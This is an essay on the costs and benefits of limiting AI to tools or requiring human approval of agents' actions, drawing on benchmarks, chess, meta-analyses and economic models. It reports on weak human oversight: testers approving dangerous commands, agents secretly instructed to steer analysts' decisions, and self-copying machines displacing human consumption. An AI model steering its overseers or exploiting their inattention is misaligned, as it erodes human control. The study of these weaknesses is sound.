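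### Intelligence from prediction

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) that intelligence and agency need not rise together. Someone driving a forklift can lift more than the winner of a strength contest, although the forklift has no aims of its own. Barak suggests that a large language model could be a forklift for intelligence. Its developers spend the vast majority of their computing power training it to continue text, and a person or another AI can then apply the resulting intelligence to their own goals.

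Barak accepts that further training or a suitable prompt can turn a model trained to predict text into an agent. But if nearly all of the model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, removing the agency should leave it nearly as intelligent. There is good reason to expect most of the intelligence to come from prediction, because the model can learn from every word of text, while an agent may work for hours before it finds out whether it succeeded.

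The *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2025, allows a rough test. The company tested the model after it had learned to predict text and again after later training, which included practice on long tasks with tools. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score rose only from 87.8% to 89.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, it fell from 35.3% to 31.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 48.1% to 75.1%.

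Moonshot used different test settings before and after the later training, which also included worked examples to imitate, so acting can't explain the whole rise. The results still support Barak's view about knowledge, since nearly all of the model's knowledge came from prediction. They give less support to the view that later training adds only a thin layer, because much of the model's ability to solve hard problems appeared during that training.

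### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler accepts that AI systems will act, but denies that the most capable AI has to be a single general agent. He expects a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a component. One of these services would develop new ones. This answers Nick Bostrom's objection, quoted by Gwern, that the economy contains too many tasks, changing too quickly, for people to write special software for each.

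Drexler argues that a general agent offers "no compelling value" because a collection of AI services can do whatever the agent could. He also argues that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop, so oversight need not slow it down. Applications that affect the outside world are harder to automate safely.

Language models supported only part of this. Drexler's later post *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* points out that they acquired broad skills with little or no learning through action, which counts against Gwern's view. But Drexler had expected specialised systems, and a single model proved able to translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler now thinks that general agents are easier to build than the report had suggested and that people will probably build them, but still sees no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable.

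With Drexler's services, a deployer can restrict the scope of a job and leave the system free to act within it. This restriction hinders the work little when the job divides into bounded tasks. It hinders the work more when the parts depend on one another, as in debugging a complex system, because a person or another system has to pass what one service learned to the next.

### The Scientist AI

A stricter proposal limits agency in training as well as in use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers on the world.

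The proposal divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). It aims to maximise intelligence, eliminate goal-directedness and keep affordances small. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system is enough for science, even when science needs experiments. The system works out which experiments would most reduce its uncertainty between competing theories, and people run them. This is the chemist's adaptive search with a handover at each round, so it keeps the benefit of choosing experiments well but takes longer.

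They also explain that someone could remove the restriction with a program that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and feeds back what happened. They accept that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits of AI without agents.

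The project has since produced a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It requires that training depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, never on the consequences of using the system. The dataset separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. If people later observe the effects of the system's predictions, they may add those observations to the data for a later training run, but not for the current one.

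The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors among predictors with about the same training error, and let C be the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The probability is then at most C × R. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards those errors, but they have not measured either number.

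The cost of restriction depends largely on whether such a predictor would be as capable as a system that learned by acting, which remains an open question. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for preparing the data but gives no completed algorithm, and competitive performance depends on separate assumptions. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is about how honest and accurate the predictions are, and it doesn't compare the predictor with an agent that can test its own answers.

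LawZero is already working on extensions that act. In its design, separate, auditable code takes any actions, and the predictor blocks those it rates as too risky. If this works, the remaining restriction will be a veto over actions, which takes much less time than having a person carry out each one.

### Whether the advantage of acting widens

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* also contains one of the few direct comparisons of the same models with and without freedom to act. The comparison uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. In one mode, the model submits a single patch without running any tests, while in the other it can run commands and edit files first. The table lists the six models with scores in both modes, ordered by their score without acting.

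| Model | Single patch, no tests | Acting with tools | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.6% | 38.8% | 2.2 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | 13.8 | 1.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% | 22.5 | 1.45 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | 14.0 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% | 19.5 | 1.37 |

Acting raised scores by an average of just under four points for the three weaker models and almost 19 for the three stronger ones. Both the gap and the ratio were larger for the stronger group, as we would expect if premise 2 is true. The sample is small, though, and the two Claude models' acting scores come from Anthropic's own tests, which may have used a more favourable setup.

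General capability doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 were almost equally good at writing a patch without tests, but when they could act, Qwen3 scored five points lower and GPT-4.1 nearly 14 points higher. Qwen3 did worse with more freedom, so the superset proof doesn't always predict how real systems perform. The most likely explanation is that some developers had trained their models to use tools and others had not, or not as well. If so, the advantage of acting grows because developers choose to train for it.

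Results from different years are harder to compare. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the original SWE-bench problems when a program selected the relevant files for it. An interface that let a model work with the files and run commands raised the figure to about 12.5%. The gain was only about 11 points, but the ratio was about seven, far above any in the table. But the early method, in which the model couldn't act, was crude, and the ratio has to fall as both scores approach 100%.

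Methods that don't let the model act freely have improved too. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a model that follows a fixed workflow, writing tests in one role and repairing code in another. It solved 60.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, more than any single-patch score in the table and only about five points below Kimi K2's score when acting. The workflow gives the model more help than it would get when writing a single patch, so part of its lead over the single-patch scores comes from the method. Its developers trained it with rewards that depended on whether its code ran correctly, so it belongs among the systems that learned by acting. They also present the fixed workflow as a way to give future agents a head start.

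Tools help even when the task is only to answer a question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a graduate-level reasoning test covering many subjects, *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* reports that Moonshot's later model scored 22.3% without tools and 44.9% with them. GPT-5 went from 26.5% to 41.7%. Gwern's prediction that acting would improve inference has therefore held. But GPT-5 was the stronger model without tools and gained less from them, so these results don't show an advantage that grows with capability. Different organisations ran the tests with and without tools, which makes the size of the gains uncertain.

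In all these tests, acting meant looking things up or trying out a solution before submitting it. A deployer can allow that and still require a person to approve anything with lasting effects. For example, a coding agent can run its tests on a copy of the software and submit a finished patch for a single review, which keeps most of the gain in the table. This arrangement is harder where no good copy exists, as in a negotiation or a chemical experiment, because a person has to approve each attempt or relay its result.

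## Whether a human check still adds value as systems improve

If an agent tests its own work and submits it for a single review, the deployer keeps most of the benefit of autonomy, but the review is worth having only if it catches faults that the tests missed. In the calculations so far, reviewers were mostly slow and expensive but did not harm the work. But in the LessWrong post *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) relayed Gwern's prediction that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because people would soon be "only a liability". On this view, a person's contribution first improves the machine's work, then makes no difference, and finally makes the work worse. A restriction that gives a person the final decision would then lower the quality of the work as well as delay it.

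This can happen even if the person's skill stays the same. Suppose a machine gets a share e of its answers wrong and a reviewer may replace any answer. The reviewer corrects a share s of the wrong answers and spoils a share f of the right ones. The review then changes the share of right answers by

e·s − (1 − e)·f.

The table follows a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 5% of the right answers.

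| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected per 10,000 answers | Right answers spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,800 | 350 | +1,450 |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | +150 |
| 5% | 300 | 475 | −175 |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | −435 |

The reviewer stops helping when the machine's error rate falls below f/(s + f), where s is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects and f is the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. In this example the threshold is about 7.7%, but it depends heavily on f. A reviewer who spoils only one right answer in 1,000 keeps helping until the error rate drops below 0.17%, and one who spoils none never makes the answers worse.

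### Human-computer chess

Chess has one of the longest records of people working with machines that kept improving. The grandmaster Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, before choosing a move. Freestyle tournaments, which began in 2004, also allowed teams and any other help. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* recounts that two amateurs with three ordinary computers won one of these tournaments in 2005. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player had a better process. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2025), human-machine teams, which players called centaurs, outperformed the best people and the best machines between 2005 and 2008, even though the engines were already superhuman.

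Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* explains that the people on these teams mainly decided which engine to follow when two disagreed, and mostly did not contribute better moves themselves. The job of choosing disappeared when engines became so strong that it no longer made sense. It returned when engines that worked on quite different principles appeared, but by then a program could do it. Researchers combined up to ten systems, and the combination played better than AlphaZero, a leading engine, did alone.

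*Modeling the Centaur* also uses a simulation to study why people lost this job. The researchers paired Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, with Maia, a weaker program that imitates human moves, and varied the method for choosing between their moves. In principle, the two together could play much better than either one alone. But a chess expert could identify only a small part of the positions in which each partner had the advantage, and a network trained without any chess expertise did better.

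Writers disagree about whether people ever stopped adding value to "centaur" chess teams, which pair a human with an engine. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* dates the end of the centaurs to the mid-2010s, after which people were "just adding noise". Defenders of the centaur reply that a player can always accept the engine's move, so a disciplined team can't be weaker than the same engine alone. Players are not always that disciplined. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura did badly at freestyle chess, which allows engine help, and the economist Tyler Cowen blamed too little trust in the machines.

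There is little direct evidence. Engine ratings come from games against other engines on equal hardware, so they don't show how a team of humans and engines would do. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* describes an attempt to compare such teams with engines alone by having an engine assess their play. Many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, the engine that made the first assessment, which could have biased the result. A repeat with a different engine compared the teams' play with play from computer tournaments up to five years more recent, which put the teams at a disadvantage.

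In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines, most top games now end in draws. When both sides play almost perfectly, a person can't improve on the engine's moves but does no harm by following them. Yet the Italian player Eros Riccio won 14 championships in a row on one correspondence server. Better hardware and opening preparation may each explain part of that run, though the preparation is itself human work. The record supports Gwern's claim that people contribute less as engines improve. It also supports the claim that their contribution becomes negative, but only in the case of players who overrule the engine too often.

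A commenter under avturchin's post objected that you can't generalise so easily from games with complete information and limited options to everything people do. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had themselves generalised from chess. That is a fair reply to people who used centaurs to predict a lasting partnership, but it doesn't show that the pessimistic lesson from chess applies elsewhere. Chess has complete rules, both players see the whole board, and the final score settles who played better, so an engine can practise and measure itself without help. An agent drafting a contract has no such score. Its user may also know things that skill alone wouldn't tell the agent, such as which clause the other side will refuse.

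### Experiments on people working with AI

Experiments outside chess give a broader test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Teams did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large effect. The table compares teams with either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

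| Results included | Team compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of these systems, the AI advised and a person made the final decision, as with a tool AI. So when the AI was better than the person, restricting it to advice made the results substantially worse than letting it decide. The measured loss is somewhat too large, because the higher of two noisy scores is often higher partly by luck.

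One set of experiments in the pool compared two tasks, using the same interface, the same source of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%, so they must have spoiled at least four of every 73 right answers the AI gave. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people working with the AI 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

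Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone hoped that generative AI would work better with people, especially on creative tasks. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The new analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in these the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by an effect size of 0.35.

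The two analyses show that more capable AI did not fix the problem, but the margins of error around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, so they don't show that the human contribution shrank between them. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, few experiments before 2024 had tried this, and the newer comparison cannot prove that dividing the task caused the improvement.

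Both analyses pool average scores for qualities such as accuracy and speed. A safety check that slightly lowers the average may still be worth keeping if it stops one disaster.

### What people catch when they approve an agent's actions

Anthropic tested directly whether people approve damaging actions, using 1,053 paid testers. The company had an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, was about to make automated review the default there, and advertises that users who switch get more done. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

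The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the automated check 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

At the level of attention they showed, the testers added little even as a second check. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers would have stopped about 17 of them if they had caught these at the same rate as the commands it stopped.

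Inattention seems to be the main problem, since the commands were plainly dangerous. Testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of that drop may be due to differences between testers, because those who click fastest also get through the most requests. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so a programmer guarding a company's customer database might read more carefully.

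Evidence from real sessions also favors automated review, but it is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted that people tire of confirming every step, but noted that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands in the test. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

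Users approve 97% of permission requests, but this is weak evidence that their review adds little, because most requests are harmless and approving those is correct. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is more informative. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but users can also compare a plan with what they want, which they know better than any automated reviewer does. Human review may therefore remain useful for plans long after it stops being useful for individual commands.

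People may also approve an agent's choices because the agent has persuaded them. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked 50 experienced analysts to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms with an agent's help. The researchers had secretly instructed each agent to favour one of two reasonable methods, picked at random, at each of four decisions. The analysts chose the method the agent favoured in 86% of decisions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other method, and 6% when it agreed with them.

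TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that both methods were defensible each time, so following the agent was not a mistake. The effect on the analysts' final recommendations was also weaker. Even so, a company that relies on its analysts as an independent check would get much less independence than it expects. About half of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

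### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill to oversee them

The testers became less careful within a single session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a slower decline, in which "oversight degrades the overseer". It starts from what Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases in which it fails. A programmer who lets an agent write the code gets less practice at looking for evidence, considering alternatives and finding faults, which are the skills needed to judge the agent's code. Beginners may never acquire these skills. The programmer also loses track of what the agent has done, which makes even simple problems harder to find.

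Mitchell and colleagues add that training can further weaken human oversight. Developers often train models on people's approval, and a tired overseer approves a doubtful plan that an alert one would not, as long as it reads well. Training on these approvals rewards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, so the next overseer has even less information to judge by.

Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation, short studies and users' own reports. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that experienced programmers get worse at reviewing code after a year with an agent. Still, when Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, some feared losing the deeper skills they need to write and check code, as HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de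 miliarde de dolari* reports.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to approve one step of a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that a better log doesn't help a reviewer who is exhausted or no longer understands the work.

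If this argument is right, requiring human approval for an agent's actions becomes less effective the more it is used, even if the agent never improves. The proposed remedy for lost skills is to have people regularly do the work without AI. This makes the restriction more expensive, because the company pays for hours in which its staff work more slowly than they could with AI.

### Checking as the scarce input

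Catalini and colleagues also expect expertise to erode, but they conclude that checking becomes more valuable. In their model, agents make work cheap to produce, so the amount of work people can rely on depends on how much they can verify. Expert checking is then the scarce input. They argue that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because users can check the results in seconds.

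In the model, the supply of experts shrinks because companies automate the entry-level work through which beginners used to become experts, and because senior staff turn their knowledge into data for training their replacements. Meanwhile, agents take on longer tasks, whose results take longer to check, and companies find it profitable to use unverified work.

So a human check can become both more valuable and rarer. The model supports premise 2, because output that has to wait for an expert falls further behind output that doesn't. It doesn't support the idea that people have nothing left to contribute.

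*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and output per developer had roughly doubled by the end. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

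| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The amount of human review rose even though the shares fell, because the total number of pull requests grew so much. The number that people commented on grew by roughly two thirds. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout and handled the extra load mostly by approving without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

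The quality of the code did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. This could mean that the missing reviews had never caught much. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems, so they rule out only a sudden collapse in quality. The company also set no limits on its staff's use of AI tools, so the results may not hold for more cautious companies.

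Open-source projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as before coding agents appeared. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when contributors are weighted equally. The steep fall, from about 50% to below 30%, was among "fleet operators", people who run many agents. People seem to have kept reviewing code where contributors still submit it at a human pace.

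### Inattention, poor judgement and rare errors

A human check may prevent little harm because the reviewer isn't paying attention or can't judge the work, or because the machine rarely makes mistakes. These causes need different responses, but a company can't tell them apart if it only counts the errors its reviewers catch.

A human check prevents an expected loss of e × a × j × L per action, where e is the share of actions that are harmful, a is the chance that the reviewer examines an action properly, j is the chance that a reviewer who does so recognises the harm, and L is the loss from a harmful action. The table uses invented figures, with L set at $10,000, and leaves out harmless actions that the reviewer blocks by mistake.

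| Reason | e | a | j | Loss prevented per action | Loss that still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 1% | 10% | 90% | $9 | $91 |
| Poor judgement | 1% | 90% | 10% | $9 | $91 |
| Rare errors | 0.11% | 90% | 90% | $9 | $2 |

If a review costs $10, all three checks lose money, and a company that looks only at its reviewers' results would drop them all. That would leave it with a safe agent only where errors are rare. In the other two cases, the agent would keep causing an expected loss of $100 per action.

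Inattention is the easiest to fix. Raising a from 10% to 60% makes the check worth $54 per action, which would justify a review costing several times as much. Mitchell and colleagues suggest presenting related actions together, enforcing breaks, rotating staff between tasks and removing targets that reward reviewers for speed. Handing routine checks to software, as Anthropic did, also works if the software does them better, and it leaves people more attention for reviewing plans.

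When reviewers can't judge the work, even perfect attention would raise the value of the check only from $9 to $10. The company needs better experts or better tools for testing the work, or it must divide the job so that people decide only the parts they understand. If it can do none of these, requiring a person to approve each action gives little protection, and the company should keep the agent away from actions that could cause large losses.

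When errors are rare, the company can drop the check or review a small sample. It still has reason to review the most dangerous actions. If one error would cost $1 million instead of $10,000, the same check prevents a loss of $891 per action on average, far more than the $10 a review costs.

A company can find out why its reviewers catch few errors by planting some among the agent's actions, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend and as Anthropic's study did. If reviewers miss the planted errors in ordinary work but find them when told to look, the problem is attention. If they still miss them when told to look, the problem is judgement. If they find the planted errors but hardly any real ones, the agent has probably become reliable, at least for errors of the kind in the test. This method gets harder to use as agents improve, because someone has to write errors as subtle as the agent's own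 and be certain that they are errors.

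## What an economy limited to AI tools would forgo

When one company requires people to approve its agents' actions, it gives up some output. If a whole economy did the same, the loss could compound, because slower research would leave everyone with less technology to build on. A report from the research organisation RAND, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), estimated that loss by simulating two economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace people in any job and multiply. Both economies begin with the same output, capital, population and technology.

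### The two economies as formulas

In Tool World, output Y depends on physical capital K, technology A and the number of human workers L:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

The exponent α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, is capital's share of income. AI doesn't appear in this formula, because it raises output only by helping researchers to improve A. In Agent World, N agents join the workforce:

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

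Here ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace. Sytsma tries values from 1 to 10, where 10 roughly describes an agent that works around the clock at twice a person's speed. The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing capital C, such as chips and data centres:

N = χC

The factor χ is the number of full-time agents that one unit of computing capital can run. Sytsma tries values from 0.00001 to 0.01. Computing capital, C, grows because society invests between 0.3% and 10% of its output in computing each year, while the price of computing falls by 15% a year. From some date between 2026 and 2030, χ can also rise as computing gets cheaper. This rise represents agents helping to create more agents.

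If both worlds had the same capital and technology, Agent World's output would be (1 + ωN/L)^0.65 times Tool World's. This ratio is 1.57 when agents do as much work as all human workers combined, 4.75 when they do ten times as much, and 20 when they do a hundred times as much. It grows without limit as agents multiply, as premise 2 requires, but only because of the production function Sytsma chose. Sytsma calls Agent World's lead "unsurprising", since population growth limits Tool World by definition.

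Research follows a similar pattern. With either tools or agents, more researchers produce more ideas, but ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while agents do research themselves, and each produces as many ideas as 1 to 20 people.

### A thousand simulations

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time with a different combination of values for the uncertain parameters.

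| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's. A few extreme runs, some with output several orders of magnitude higher, pull this average up. The median growth rates imply a much smaller gap, because an economy that grows at 4.6% instead of 2.0% for 20 years ends up about 1.65 times as large.

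Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of the runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs, computing was scarce and the agents were inefficient. The research formula for Agent World also leaves out the boost that people get from AI tools, so a few weak agents can be worth less than good tools, but a real economy that allowed agents could also keep its tools.

Agents add little to growth until they dominate research. Growth is only marginally faster than in Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but far faster by 2045 when they make up 90% or more. Sytsma's report is inconsistent about the size of that larger advantage, giving it as more than 15 percentage points in one passage, 25 or more in another and over 30 in a third.

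Part of this apparent threshold comes from measuring agents as a share. With 100 human researchers, raising agents' share of the research workforce from 10% to 50% means going from 11 agents to 100, while raising it from 50% to 90% means going from 100 to 900. Runs with that many agents in research also tend to have a great many producing goods. In this model, the economy would forgo most of the gain if a rule limited agents to half of the research workforce, but none of it if the rule only kept the 100 people in their jobs.

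### How much safety would justify Tool World

Sytsma also calculated how valuable Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be to make up for the lost output. Sytsma first discounted each run's output at 8% a year. Then, for each world, Sytsma found the guaranteed sum that a planner would value as highly as the gamble over all 1,000 runs, and compared the two sums.

Through 2045, the difference is worth 2.8 years of 2025 output to a planner who hardly minds risk, and 1.2 years to one who is very averse to it. Cautious planners value Agent World less because much of its advantage comes from a few lucky runs. Agent World's economy ends up 3.55 times as large, but both figures are low because the gap opens late and, at an 8% discount rate, a dollar of output in 2045 is worth only 21 cents in 2025. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the threshold rises to between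 2.4 and 7.7 years of output.

These thresholds are costs before counting harm. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, shows how to compare them with a risk of catastrophe. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Stanford GSB (2026) puts American output per head at around $86,000. At these values, 1.2 years of output is worth as much as avoiding a 1.0% risk of death, and 2.8 years as much as avoiding a 2.4% risk. Over the longer horizon, the equivalent risks range from 2.1% to 6.6%.

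Even if agents were as productive as RAND imagines, limiting AI to tools until 2045 would be worth its economic cost if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. This estimate counts only people alive today and assumes that the restriction removes the risk. Merely postponing the danger to 2046 would be worth much less.

Agents might also save lives, which could justify accepting more risk. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) weighs growth of 10% a year against a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. A planner with little aversion to risk would accept a 33% chance. A moderately averse one would accept 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain more from extra years of life than from extra goods. But if the same growth also halved death rates, even the more cautious planner would accept a 25% chance. How much an economy limited to AI tools would forgo therefore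 depends largely on how many of the medical advances it would still get, and how soon.

A restriction also doesn't have to last until 2045. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), which Sytsma cites, finds that when a technology may cause disasters, gradual adoption can be the best policy because it gives people time to learn about the risks. Sytsma estimates that starting the multiplication of agents one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's output. By Jones's measure, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of death by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile. The 60% estimate is probably too high, because it shifts the whole economy forward by a year, including the growth that would have happened anyway. The same method gives about 20% of a year's output for an economy growing at a steady 2%.

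### What the gap leaves out

Restriction alone does not explain the gap between RAND's two worlds, because the worlds also have different AI systems. Tool World has narrow, specialised AI that never becomes generally intelligent, while the AI in Agent World can do any job at least as well as a person. A government or company restricting AI agents would be choosing an arrangement found in neither world, such as a general AI that designs a factory and waits for engineers to approve the plans.

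Tool World's AI also adds little to output, only 3% after 20 years, because it assists researchers but does not directly help workers such as accountants and nurses. If tools instead made the average worker 50% more productive by 2045, Tool World's output would be 30% higher and Agent World's lead in a typical run would fall from 65% to 27%, all else equal.

Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and treats everything agents produce as a benefit to people. The results are therefore an upper bound on what agents could add, and they don't include an estimate of the harm. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which some of what machines produce doesn't benefit people. Machines in that model can make either goods for people or copies of themselves.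 If buyers can't perfectly tell ordinary machines from ones that copy themselves too readily, the latter take over, and human consumption falls to zero while the machines keep making more machines. Such an economy could still look very productive in the statistics.

### Weak links

Premise 2 depends most on the assumption that agents can replace people in every job. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume more narrowly that a machine can completely replace a person within a task, but that more of one task can't make up for too little of another. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs someone to operate. Jones and Tonetti call the scarcest tasks weak links.

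A number σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If AI performs tasks that account for a share s of today's output, and performs them in unlimited quantity, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country 2% richer. Half of all paid work accounts for a third of output, and unlimited AI labour in that half would raise output by 50%. At this σ, the formula is Amdahl's law with shares of cost in place of shares of time. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which reduces the 50% gain to less than 20%.

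In RAND's production function, a hundred agents per human worker, each as productive as a person, multiply output by 20, and a thousand multiply it by 89. But in the weak-link example, output can't rise by more than 50%, however many agents there are. There, the advantage of autonomy stops growing once agents have done all they can on the tasks open to them, and grows again only when they become able to do new ones.

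The same reasoning shows when a rule requiring human approval becomes expensive. Suppose approvals account for 1% of today's costs, AI does everything it can in unlimited quantity, and σ is 0.5. The cost of the rule depends on how much other work only people can do:

| Share of today's costs in other work that only people can do | Output without the rule (today = 1) | Output with the rule | Ratio |
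|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3.03 | 2.94 | 1.03 |
| 9% | 11.1 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 0% | Unlimited | 100 | Unlimited |

When a third of the economy still depends on people, the approval rule reduces output by 3%. Once approval is the only work people still do, it limits the output of everything else. People who lost other work could become approvers, which would raise the limit in the bottom row but not remove it. On this account, premise 2 is nearly false at first and becomes true late and abruptly, as AI learns the last few tasks. RAND's model corresponds to the bottom row because it contains no work that only people can do.

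How soon an economy gets there is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The simulated economy follows almost the same path for about 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always do some of the tasks, so a permanent requirement for human involvement would cost almost nothing over that period.

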